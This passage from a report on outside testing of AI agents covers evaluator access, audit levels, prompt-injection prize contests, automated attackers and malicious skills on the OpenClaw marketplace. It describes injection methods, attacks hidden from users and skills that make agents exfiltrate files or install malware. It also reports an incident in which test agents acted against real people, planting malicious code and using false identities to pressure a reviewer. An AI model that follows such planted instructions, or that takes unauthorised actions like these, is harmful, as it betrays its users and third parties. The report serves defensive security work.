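Companies also want to keep unreleased products secret from competitors, and testing before release is worth some secrecy because it can prevent harm to customers. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that early access may give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

Testers who want access to the next model have a reason not to annoy the company that controls it. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rely on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Companies usually give them a few weeks at most, and sometimes only days. Evaluators have also had to work with very low usage limits and with models that changed partway through a test.

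AISI is in a stronger position because the government pays its staff. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra in November. This is encouraging, but one company's cooperation over two months does not show what would happen if AISI's findings could delay a major launch.

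Keeping a product secret before launch is also a temporary reason to restrict testing. Once the product is on sale, competitors can buy it, so the vendor needs another reason to keep testers out.

### Deep access and narrow selection

An accident at AISI itself supports the argument that deep access requires trust. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in July 2026 in which the institute ran seven models 122 times in all, with open internet access. AISI could also turn off the developers' filters because it was what it calls a "trusted testing partner". It counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people and organisations, spread over ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

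In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and discovered the incident when its security staff noticed unusual network traffic, three days after the behaviour began. It then contained the incident within about an hour.

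If this can happen at a specialist government institute, giving thousands of strangers similar access would be reckless. But the incident also shows that choosing a trustworthy tester is not enough. AISI had good intentions, and the problem came from an unrestricted internet connection and inadequate monitoring. It has since begun adding tighter network controls and live monitoring to these tests. These measures would reduce the risk from any tester, including those the vendor knows less well.

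Selecting only familiar people can miss risks the company hasn't thought of. According to CSET, a company's predictions about what its model might do determine both whom it recruits for a red team and what it asks them to try. If nobody at the company has thought about payroll fraud, the company probably won't recruit anyone who knows how payroll departments work.

Secure testing environments could let vendors admit a wider range of testers, including people with an unusual idea but no reputation yet. Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored devices, supervised work on company premises, and isolated systems that protect the vendor's secrets from the tester and the tester's methods from the vendor. Researchers have tried one such isolated system with Anthropic and AISI, though only on small models that were not in commercial use.

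### Limited triage and missed concerns

The last argument for gating is that reviewers have limited time. A group of 50 experienced people will send fewer bad reports than the public, and staff can answer their questions. This is a serious practical advantage, because many open bounties have struggled with AI-written reports.

However, the people who write the best reports may not encounter the problems that matter most to users. An expert in jailbreaks may never connect an assistant to a shared family calendar, use it with a screen reader or run a small shop's accounts through it. CSET recommends public red-teaming exercises partly because they reach users who otherwise have few ways to describe how a model behaves. Many agent flaws arise when an application exchanges data with other services. CSET notes that most exercises miss such failures because they test a model in isolation.

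A shortage of reviewers justifies limiting the number of reports, but it is a poor reason to decide in advance whose reports deserve attention. Vendors can reserve a few places in each private campaign for people who use the product in unusual ways, and pair them with a professional who can turn their complaints into reproducible reports. This would take some staff time, but far less than a fully open programme.

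### What each level of access can reveal

Brundage and colleagues distinguish several levels of access to AI systems. Black-box testers send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box testers also get a partial view of how the system works, and white-box testers can examine the model's weights and internal activity. Separate "outside-the-box" access covers material such as source code, logs, training details and company documents. The table applies this scheme to the spreadsheet theft and similar flaws.

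| Access | What it adds | Example of an agent flaw it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product | What any customer sees | A hidden instruction makes the assistant send a file |
| Black-box, with special settings | Several model versions, or filters switched off | The attack returns in a newer model, or works whenever the filter misses it |
| Grey-box | Some of the model's written reasoning or the probabilities of its outputs | The model recognises the instruction as suspicious but follows it anyway |
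| White-box | Weights and internal activity | Someone has trained the model to obey a secret trigger |
| Code and logs | How the harness works and what agents have done | One route for sending files skips the approval step, or earlier thefts went unnoticed |
| Policies, records and staff | How the company makes decisions | A manager approved a launch despite a known flaw |

For finding flaws in agents, access to code and logs is probably more useful than access to the model's weights, which are among an AI company's most closely guarded assets. A reviewer with the harness's source code can list every function that sends data out of an account and check whether each one asks for approval. An outsider might need thousands of attempts to find one that doesn't. With logs, the reviewer can also search for cases in which an agent read a stranger's email and then sent a file to an address the user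 had never contacted.

Company records can show why a flaw went unfixed. Suppose three researchers reported the salary-file attack over six months and staff closed each report as intended behaviour. A black-box tester would find the same attack again. An auditor who read the reports and interviewed the staff could identify the faulty rule that led them to reject the reports.

Deeper access also creates more risk. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), a paper about auditors who work inside a company, notes that access to assets such as model weights can create a danger of catastrophic misuse. Information about a company's governance is much less sensitive for security, although it may embarrass the company. Vendors therefore have a good security reason to refuse most testers access to the weights, but a weaker one to withhold the minutes of a launch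 meeting from an auditor.

Some tests work better without special access. To test a vendor's claim that it detects people who spread an attack over many accounts, the tester has to use ordinary accounts that the vendor has not exempted from monitoring. Brundage and colleagues note that special treatment would undermine such a test, and that getting legal protection may be the greater obstacle.

Most outside evaluators still had only black-box access in January 2026, according to the same paper. A few government institutes and non-profits had been given more, such as limited internal documents or model versions with fewer safeguards. Outsiders rarely, if ever, saw training data or a model's internals.

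### Independent auditors and levels of assurance

An audit should help people outside a company judge how far they can rely on its claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an auditor has checked. An auditor at the lowest level accepts many of the company's statements, while one at the highest tries to rule out deliberate deception.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss |
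|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Tests of one system and selected documents | Staff who do not follow the written policy |
| 2: moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Direct checks, internal records and staff interviews | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample |
| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Access to any system or decision, with constant monitoring | Very sophisticated deception |
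| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of evading inspection |

The paper recommends level 1 for all leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The paper estimates that, with heavy investment, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but both dates are uncertain.

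Even the cheapest audit costs about as much as Google's AI bounty paid researchers in its first three months, and the conclusion covers only one system and may soon be out of date. Such audits seem a poor way to search for individual flaws. They are better for checking things bounty hunters cannot see, such as whether the company fixes reported flaws and requires someone to approve wider permissions before a launch.

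Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might approve a public assistant without seeing an internal version with much broader permissions.

Changes to a product create a similar problem, because enabling a new tool or relaxing a filter can make an earlier conclusion wrong. The paper proposes that certificates lapse when something important changes, but acknowledges that nobody has agreed on what counts as important. This question is urgent for agent platforms. A full review of each new connector would be far too expensive, but one connector that can send money might change the risk more than a new model does. A sensible trigger for a new review would be any change that lets agents take a new kind of action without approval.

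The proposal also leaves out much of the agent supply chain. It focuses on developers of leading models whose weights are not public, and excludes companies that deploy or integrate these models without significantly extending what the models can do. It would probably exclude a small firm that writes a payroll connector, or an employer that gives its AI assistant too many permissions.

The hardest question is who should pay. Companies in many industries choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who rely on a few large clients. They say payment must not depend on the result, but they consider this rule insufficient because an auditor may still soften a finding to be hired again.

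Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. An AI audit firm with no other business and equal fees from every client would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. There may not be that many leading developers willing to hire the same firm. AI may need a higher limit, and firms could also reduce their dependence on each developer by taking on other work.

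They want progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026, and at level 3 they would require funding from someone other than the audited company. They also ask AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent checks on the quality of audits. A public-interest body, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies, could then withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and may benefit if demand for audits grows, but their warning about payment is more credible because it applies to their own field.

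Developers could pay a fixed levy into a common fund that assigns the auditors. The money would still come from the industry, but no company could reward a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. Insurers could also pay for audits. An insurer that covers businesses against theft by hijacked agents loses money if an auditor misses a serious flaw, so it has an interest in a strict audit. It would still need the developer's permission to inspect the platform, but could press for it by charging higher premiums to businesses that use unaudited platforms.

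## Prize competitions for attacking agents

In a prize competition, several AI companies, and sometimes a government, fund a shared pool, and entrants compete for it by attacking the companies' models. Almost anyone can enter, as in a public bounty, but the targets are agents in simulated environments, a separate organiser sets the rules, and the event usually ends after a few weeks. Entrants need no permission from third parties because they don't access real mailboxes or shops. They also attack many vendors' models on the same tasks, which no vendor's own bounty can offer.

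The best-documented competitions for agents have run on the Arena, a website owned by the security company Gray Swan. Other firms have started their own. For example, CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) is an online game in which players manipulate agents for a share of $100,000 in prizes. Anyone can enter, and no technical skills are needed.

### How a contest runs

Sponsors supply money and access to models, including unreleased ones. The organiser writes scenarios, each with an agent, tools, an ordinary task and a harmful action the agent should refuse. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the entrant controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The entrant succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and omits it from the summary. The inbox is fake, and the tools' outputs come from a language model or a prepared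 file.

Entrants use a web page that shows how the agent responds but not which model they are attacking. In its 2026 contest, Gray Swan gave each entrant a different set of false names for the models and listed the models alphabetically by those names, so that people would not all start with the same model or go after a famous one. Entrants could experiment freely and asked for a verdict only when an attack seemed to have worked.

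Software judges the entries first, since no panel could read tens of thousands of submissions. An entrant who thinks the software is wrong can appeal to a person. In 2025 AISI reviewed every appeal and helped to calibrate the automated judging. This removes one weakness of bounties, where the company that decides whether a report is valid also has to pay for it. However, the organiser, Gray Swan, is not entirely neutral. Its *Latest News* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its security platform, so Gray Swan has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with companies whose models it ranks.

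### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge of 2025

AISI was the main sponsor of a contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers also funded it. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios, which the organisers released in four weekly waves. Entrants tried to make agents leak private data, pursue goals that overrode their rules, produce forbidden content or take forbidden actions. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

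Gray Swan (2025) divided $171,800 in prizes among 161 people. Some prizes went to those who broke the most models, some to the fastest, and some to the first person to break a particular model in a particular scenario. Entrants could also earn money by finding harmless requests that a model refused. This was a good idea, because a vendor could otherwise make its agent look secure by having it refuse so many requests that it was useless.

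The top five entrants all finished with 924 unique breaks, so speed decided their order. As 924 is 21 times 44, they had probably broken nearly every combination of model and scenario available to them. Every model failed many times in every scenario. The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 1.47% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on to 6.49% against Llama 3.3 70B. Seven models were anonymous in the published ranking at their developers' request, so customers could not use the results to compare them.

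Indirect injections, which can reach an agent through email from strangers, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

Gray Swan counted 62,137 breaks in about 1.8 million chats, an overall success rate of 3.5%. An average of two groups cannot be lower than both of them, so the paper's figures of 27.1% and 5.7% must have been calculated differently, perhaps by leaving out some of the practice attempts. The nearly fivefold gap is therefore better evidence than either percentage, but it may partly reflect the choice of tasks, because the scenarios for direct and indirect attacks differed and some were presumably easier than others.

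### Attacks that the user does not notice

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, smaller competition on the same website. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena lasted three weeks, offered $40,000 and excluded direct attacks. Its 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools (18), write code (15) or operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard (8).

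Entrants had to get the agent to take the harmful action without revealing any sign of the attack in its final reply to the user. The researchers added this requirement because most users read only the final reply, even though agents often keep a log of their actions. An entrant gets nothing if the assistant in the email scenario hides the deadline message but then mentions that a marketing email gave it odd instructions, because the user can still undo the damage.

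Two automated judges checked these conditions. The "tool judge" was an ordinary program that compared the agent's actions with the target action. The "prompt judge" was a language model that scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the attack had to score above 7 on each. Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, seven used only the tool judge and two used only the prompt judge.

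The prompt judge did not see the attacker's text, which was sensible because text that can mislead an agent might also mislead a judge. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that models used as judges can be manipulated. The threshold of 7 came from experience with earlier contests, and the organisers did not test it on this one, so some borderline verdicts could easily have gone the other way.

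| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge, 2025 | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, published 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 (results cover 37) |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate by model | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The rates in the two columns are not comparable, since the later contest had newer models, harder conditions for success and no direct attacks.

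### How the measure changes the verdict

Dziemian and colleagues reported that 3.2% of attacks in the Arena succeeded, counting all attempts, including those that entrants never submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 attacks that entrants did submit, 12.8% succeeded. Both rates are correct, but quoting only the second could make attacks seem four times as likely to succeed.

The choice of what to count matters even more when comparing models. Claude Opus 4.5 did best in the Arena and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst, but the size of the gap between them depends on the measure.

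| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts that produced the harmful action, concealed or not | About 2% | About 16% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Attacks from a collection of past successes that worked in a later test | 2.5% | 45% |

Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 17 times as often per attempt as attacks on Opus 4.5, but they broke less than three times as many scenarios. Gemini's per-attempt rate was high partly because of scenarios in which it operated a computer, where attackers succeeded 16.2% of the time. In the later test, Qwen3 VL 235B and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier both did worse than Gemini, failing against 53% and 51% of the collected attacks.

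The 0.5% success rate for Opus is an average across scenarios that varied widely. Entrants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus, so about 60 succeeded. If they spread their attempts evenly, each scenario received about 324, and the success rate in the 13 scenarios that someone broke was about 60 ÷ (13 × 324), or 1.4%. No attempt succeeded in the other 24, but that does not prove those scenarios are safe. If a scenario's true success rate were 0.9%, all 324 attempts would still fail about one time in twenty.

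For a vendor deciding whether an agent should be allowed to pay invoices, the number of broken scenarios is probably more useful than the success rate per attempt, because an attacker who finds an attack that works can reuse it. The rate per attempt mostly shows how much searching this takes, which helps a customer estimate how many criminals will make the effort. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports the share of scenarios broken within a given number of tries, a measure closer to the attacker's position. With attacks that the organisers had selected from the 2025 contest, one try was enough in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. For most models, 10 to 100 tries were enough in nearly all scenarios.

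### Attacks that work on several models

After the Arena closed, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and ran them against all 13 models and two others. Of the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. Of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, 25% to 64% worked on the more vulnerable models, but only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none worked on Opus 4.5.

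The 2025 contest had shown the same pattern. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) put the share of attacks that transfer to other models at 15% to 50%. The Arena's researchers think that an attack can beat strong safety training only by exploiting something basic about how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness.

The transfer results call for some caution because the sample of 44 attacks is small. Entrants could also adapt an idea that had worked on one model for use on the next, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are. Many attacks failed even when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten, although attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. A transfer rate of 44% to 81% is therefore roughly what one would expect if attacks on Opus worked about as well on other companies'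 models as on Opus itself.

A few attacks were even more general. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical texts that worked in at least three scenarios after small changes. The largest family worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the families each came from a single entrant, and these four people wrote 98 of the 117 attacks.

This result partly supports both sides of the dispute over open access. A gated programme with the right four people would have found most of the universal attacks without the other 460 entrants. But the organisers did not know who those four would be, and an open contest was a cheap way to find out. In 2025 the ten best entrants won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI, which is a reasonable way to move people from an open contest into gated work.

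### The price of a successful attack

The 2025 challenge paid $171,800 for about 62,000 successful attacks, or about $2.77 each. The Arena paid $40,000 for 8,648, or $4.63 each. A standing bounty typically pays hundreds of dollars for a valid report, so competitions look much cheaper.

Much of the difference arises because a bounty pays once for a flaw, while a contest may count thousands of successes that use the same few tricks. Counting each of the 968 combinations of model and scenario in the 2025 challenge only once raises the price to about $177 per combination. This is still not the price per distinct flaw, because one trick can break many combinations.

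The prize money also does not cover most of the entrants' labour. If each attempt in the Arena took one minute, entrants spent about 4,500 hours. At $50 an hour, their time was worth $226,000, more than five times the prizes. On the same assumptions, entrants' time in the 2025 challenge was worth $1.5 million. Its 161 winners received an average of $1,067, and more than nine in ten entrants received nothing. Many presumably took part for fun, practice or reputation, but organisers cannot rely on that indefinitely.

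Organisers and sponsors have other costs that the prize pool doesn't cover. Someone has to build the scenarios, run the models, check the judging software and hear appeals. Public funds paid for AISI's share of that work. Afterwards, the developers have to train their models against the attacks or change the software around them.

Prize rules also affect what a sponsor gets for its money. Paying for the total number of breaks encourages entrants to reuse one good trick everywhere. Nasr and colleagues instead ran a contest in which longer successful attacks scored lower. They paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, and another entrant could take the prize by finding a shorter one. This kept people working on challenges that someone had already solved. It may also have discouraged long attacks that would have worked better.

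### How far the results apply to live platforms

Entrants in the Arena had advantages that a criminal would rarely have. They saw the whole conversation before the point of attack and knew the exact action they had to cause. A criminal who emails a stranger's assistant has to guess what the user will ask and which tools the assistant can use. Most of the models also ran without the reasoning they can write out before answering. In one comparison, 30% of the collected attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 with its reasoning on and 35% with it off.

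Gray Swan had also asked vendors to turn off the filters that normally screen their models' inputs and outputs. It tests such filters in a separate 2026 contest, the Safeguards Challenge. Separate tests show whether the model or the filter failed. But customers use the two together, and neither contest measures the combination on a real platform.

Artificial tasks may have raised attackers' success rates as well. Attackers succeeded least often against coding agents, in 2.5% of attempts, compared with 4.8% for agents that call tools. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from records of real programming sessions, and they suspect that models handle such material better because it resembles their safety training. If so, more realistic versions of the other scenarios might have produced fewer successful attacks.

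Other features of the contest put the attackers at a disadvantage. They had to succeed with one message, whereas a criminal can plant several or continue an email exchange over days. They also had to conceal the attack, which may not matter to a thief who needs only one transfer.

The success rates reported by Dziemian and colleagues measure what 464 people managed in three weeks for a share of $40,000. Automated attackers have since done much better against some of the same models in the same scenarios, so Dziemian and colleagues go too far in describing their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to an attack in a single message.

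Uneven effort by attackers can also distort the results. Most models in the Arena faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and attack success rates had no clear connection with the number of attackers, so the broad ranking is probably right, but smaller differences may mean little. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without a filter called PromptGuard and 23.8% of the time with it. PromptGuard looks for malicious text, so it is unlikely to have helped the attackers. More likely, different people attacked the two versions, or they had learned from one before trying the other. If success rates can more than double for such reasons, they are a poor basis for choosing between a model at 2% and one at 3%.

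Even a perfectly run contest of this kind tests only part of an agent platform. It uses imitation tools, so vendors still need people to attack the actual product to find problems such as a faulty login in a real mail connector, an unsafe default setting or a way to skip the approval step.

### What human crowds still add

In 2025 people were still better than software at breaking defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, using both automated attacks and a contest with more than 500 participants. In the 29 scenarios where they could compare people with an automated search, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario.

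That comparison favours the human entrants, as the researchers acknowledge. Up to 500 people could try a scenario, but the search ran only once. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success, at least one of three runs would succeed 97% of the time, although the search would probably keep failing on hard scenarios. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search. So the crowd did well because it was large and varied, and the typical entrant was less successful than the software.

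By July 2026, an automated attacker had outperformed people. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models while training those models to resist it. On a copy of the Arena, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, all kept out of its training, compared with 13% for people. The announcement does not give the number of attempts each side made, and GPT-5.1 had joined the original contest partway through, so the human figure may reflect limited effort. However, the gap is so large that this probably does not explain all of it.

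GPT-Red also successfully attacked a live agent, which ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a close simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. This is a small piece of evidence that attacks on simulated agents can carry over to live ones, which competitions on simulated agents had not shown.

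Academic researchers have had similar success with far less money. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built attack software that records what has worked before. Given up to ten tries at each of 21 Arena scenarios it had not practised on, it broke Claude Sonnet 4.5 in nine (42.9%) and Claude Opus 4.5 in one (4.8%). The Arena's entrants broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios, but they needed about 12,000 attempts, compared with at most 210 for the software. The evidence so far suggests that software is much more efficient, but that a crowd with enough time can still break a model that withstands a quick automated search.

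Automated attackers also tend to reuse the same techniques. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compared several attackers in *AUTOPI*, using a catalogue of 34 injection techniques. One broke 84% of scenarios against an open model, but more than 99% of its successes included a claim to authority. A model trained on such attacks may learn to resist claims to authority but remain vulnerable to other techniques. Their own attacker, AutoPI, works through the catalogue systematically and succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques. However, it covers only techniques already in the catalogue, so it does not remove the need to discover new ones.

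Software can also find new kinds of attack. OpenAI reports that its internal automated testing found a new class of prompt injections, which led it to update its Atlas browsing agent. The company also credits an early version of GPT-Red with finding a "novel class" of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. But imitated reasoning was already among the most common successful methods people used in the spring 2025 challenge. The two methods may differ in detail, but a developer who had studied the contest closely would at least have had a head start.

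A varied crowd perhaps helps most with language. IMDA (2026), Singapore's media and technology regulator, ran a red teaming challenge with participants from across the Asia-Pacific region. In one example, someone needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get protected information out of a model in English, but one simple question in Khmer worked immediately. A single example is little evidence of how common such gaps are, but an English-speaking security team would probably not have found this one. Software can translate its attacks, but none of the three rival attackers that Damianakis and Psounis tested succeeded by switching languages.

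AI companies evidently still think crowds of human testers are worth paying for. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a contest for attacking leading companies' models. The prize money was $300,000, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI plans to keep using human testers alongside GPT-Red. It would make sense to pay testers less for repeating known attacks, which software now does more cheaply, and more for finding methods, languages and situations that the software has missed. Organisers could run automated attackers first and offer prizes only for attacks they don't find.

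### Who receives the attacks

A competition produces thousands of working attacks, many of which will stay useful to criminals for a long time. In 2025 the sponsoring developers received the full set. Dziemian and colleagues were stricter with the Arena's data:

| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Participating developers | Attacks on their own models and on models with public weights |
| AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI | All the data |
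| The public | The test software, and 95 attacks on Qwen that worked on no closed model |

Outside researchers can also ask for an evaluation on the full benchmark without seeing the attacks. The US institute CAISI will use the data to improve its own tests and to advise on the design of later contests, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

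Keeping most of the attacks from the public seems right, but it means outsiders cannot check the judges' verdicts, and the 95 public attacks are a weak sample by design.

Restricting what the developers receive is harder to defend, given how well attacks transfer. A company with a weaker closed model would benefit greatly from the 44 attacks that succeeded against Opus, since about half or more would probably work on its own product, but the Arena's rules prevent it from getting them. Anthropic understandably wants to keep them from competitors' staff until it can train against them. A compromise would be to wait a few months, then give each developer the attacks first used on other models that also worked on its own. The researchers have already run the tests that would identify these attacks.

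Developers and evaluators also reuse the attacks to test new models. Damianakis and Psounis report that Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set from the public competition when they evaluate new models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on new models, draws its attacks from 19 Arena competitions and keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. Replaying old attacks takes few resources and makes it easy to compare models. But developers who received attacks on their own models can train against them, and a model may then score well only because it has learned to resist old attacks. Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold new contests every quarter, with new scenarios and current models, so that the benchmark does not become outdated in this way.

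## Community audits of open-source agents and their add-on marketplaces

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps, had no large vendor to pay for bounties or prize competitions when it became popular. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025, and by 26 August 2026 about 388,000 people had starred its code on GitHub, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Security companies, academics and volunteers have done much of the outside testing, choosing their own targets and methods. Many of them looked at ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills.

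### How a skill gets an agent's permissions

A skill's instructions are in a text file named SKILL.md, sometimes with scripts alongside it. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues), a study by OpenClaw's foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA, an agent loads the full text when the skill's description seems useful for the task. The model then follows the instructions with whatever permissions it already has. If the agent can read the company drive and send mail, an attacker can use a skill for summarising meetings to tell it to send out the salary spreadsheet, without needing to write a deceptive email.

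OpenClaw does little by default to limit damage. Under OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, the agent runs commands directly on the user's machine unless the user turns on a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code. Version 2.0 added a sandbox for untrusted code in August 2026, but it is also off by default, according to The Register's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026).

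Because skills are public and mostly plain text, anyone can download thousands of them and search for suspicious instructions. This requires no vendor permission and avoids most of the legal problems of testing live services.

However, an agent may read more than a skill's published text. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), a study by the security company Snyk, found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills relied on outside code or instructions that a reviewer could not verify. Whoever controls the outside address can change what the skill does after a reviewer has approved it. One such skill told agents to check regularly for new instructions from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook's operator could have used those instructions to hijack the agents of 1.5 million users.

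### From the first malicious skills to routine scanning

Attackers uploaded at least 14 malicious skills to ClawHub between 27 and 29 January 2026, according to Secure Blink's *Open Claw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills*. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that publishing a skill required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old.

At about the same time, OpenClaw fixed CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in its own code. Its control page accepted a server address from a web link and sent the user's access token there without asking, so an attacker could take over the agent of anyone who opened a malicious link. Installing version 2026.1.29 removed this flaw, but a similar update could not have removed the malicious skills, because OpenClaw was working as designed when it followed them.

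The security company Koi audited every skill on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 of the 2,857 skills were malicious and that 335 of these apparently came from one campaign. A typical malicious skill was presented as a tool for summarising YouTube videos, but its instructions required the user to install another program first. On a Mac, this program was Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month.

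ClawHub added a button for reporting skills within a day or two. It later began checking skills with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through about seventy antivirus engines, and with ClawScan, its own automated review. On 1 June it announced it would also use a scanner from NVIDIA. OpenClaw combines these checks with manual moderation, and ClawHub can block downloads of releases it has marked as malicious.

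The project also began publishing many security advisories. One, OSV's *OpenClaw exec allowlist safeBins short-option bypass could permit arbitrary file write*, describes a flaw in a list of commands that the agent could run without approval. The list included programs that seemed harmless, such as one for sorting text, but an attacker could add an option that made the program write a file. OpenClaw now turns fixed flaws into automated rules that check new code for the same mistake, and had 148 such rules when it described the method.

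### No bounty, but plenty of reports

OpenClaw's security policy states that there is "no bug bounty program and no budget for paid reports", wording the project added on 30 January 2026. Websites about OpenClaw contradict one another on whether it pays for reports.

Despite the lack of money, researchers sent OpenClaw 1,309 reports through GitHub between 10 January and 30 April, about twelve a day. OpenClaw published 535 of them as advisories and closed 746, or 57%, as invalid. The invalid share was higher among reports labelled critical, at 95 of 109, or 87%. Steinberger thinks researchers value a CVE in such a famous project as a career credential. If so, ending a bounty may reduce bad reports less for a famous project than for an obscure one.

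The project still got a lot of useful work for free. If outsiders had reported all 535 published flaws and OpenClaw had paid about $590 for each, the average reward from OpenAI's security programme early in the year, it would have owed them about $316,000.

The extra work fell on the maintainers, most of whom have other jobs. If they spent half an hour on each invalid report, they would spend 373 hours in total, or more than nine working weeks. They also had to handle contributors who used automated tools to submit hundreds of code changes at once. According to GitHub, some people copied other contributors' changes to earn badges that the maintainers had been using as a sign of trust. Limits based on reputation can discourage bad reports only if reputation is hard to fake.

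OpenClaw now requires reporters to reproduce the flaw, demonstrate its impact and suggest a fix. The first two requirements are sensible given the volume of AI-written reports. The third seems too strict for unpaid testers, since someone can find a serious flaw without knowing how to repair it. The policy also excludes prompt injection unless it bypasses a control such as a sandbox or an approval rule. The salary-spreadsheet email would probably be out of scope if the user had allowed the agent to read files and send mail unprompted.

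Large companies pay for some of OpenClaw's security, but not through bounties. Tencent supplies full-time maintainers, some of whom work on ClawHub. OpenAI, where Steinberger now runs a team, provides computing power and a tool that finds and fixes flaws. This kind of support may be more useful than prize money, because the project needs people to check and fix flaws more than it needs people to report them. But the sponsors can withdraw their support, and they have more reason to fund work that helps their own products.

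### Why the audits' counts differ

*ClawdPwned*, a study listed at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, examined 2,556 skills, nearly as many as Koi. It judged only 49 of them (1.9%) likely to be malicious, compared with Koi's 12%.

The two audits looked for somewhat different things. Koi mostly found skills that trick people into installing malware. *ClawdPwned* judged skills against a list of ten risks for applications built on language models. It counted a skill that manipulates Reddit votes, which harms other people more than the person who installs it. None of the five malicious skills it names is on Koi's list of 341. Timing may also explain some of the difference. Removing Koi's 341 skills from the 2,857 would leave 2,516, so *ClawdPwned* may have collected its sample after ClawHub deleted most of them.

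Some of its percentages are also puzzling. It reports that 92.4% of malicious skills disclosed sensitive information, but no whole number of skills out of 49 gives that percentage.

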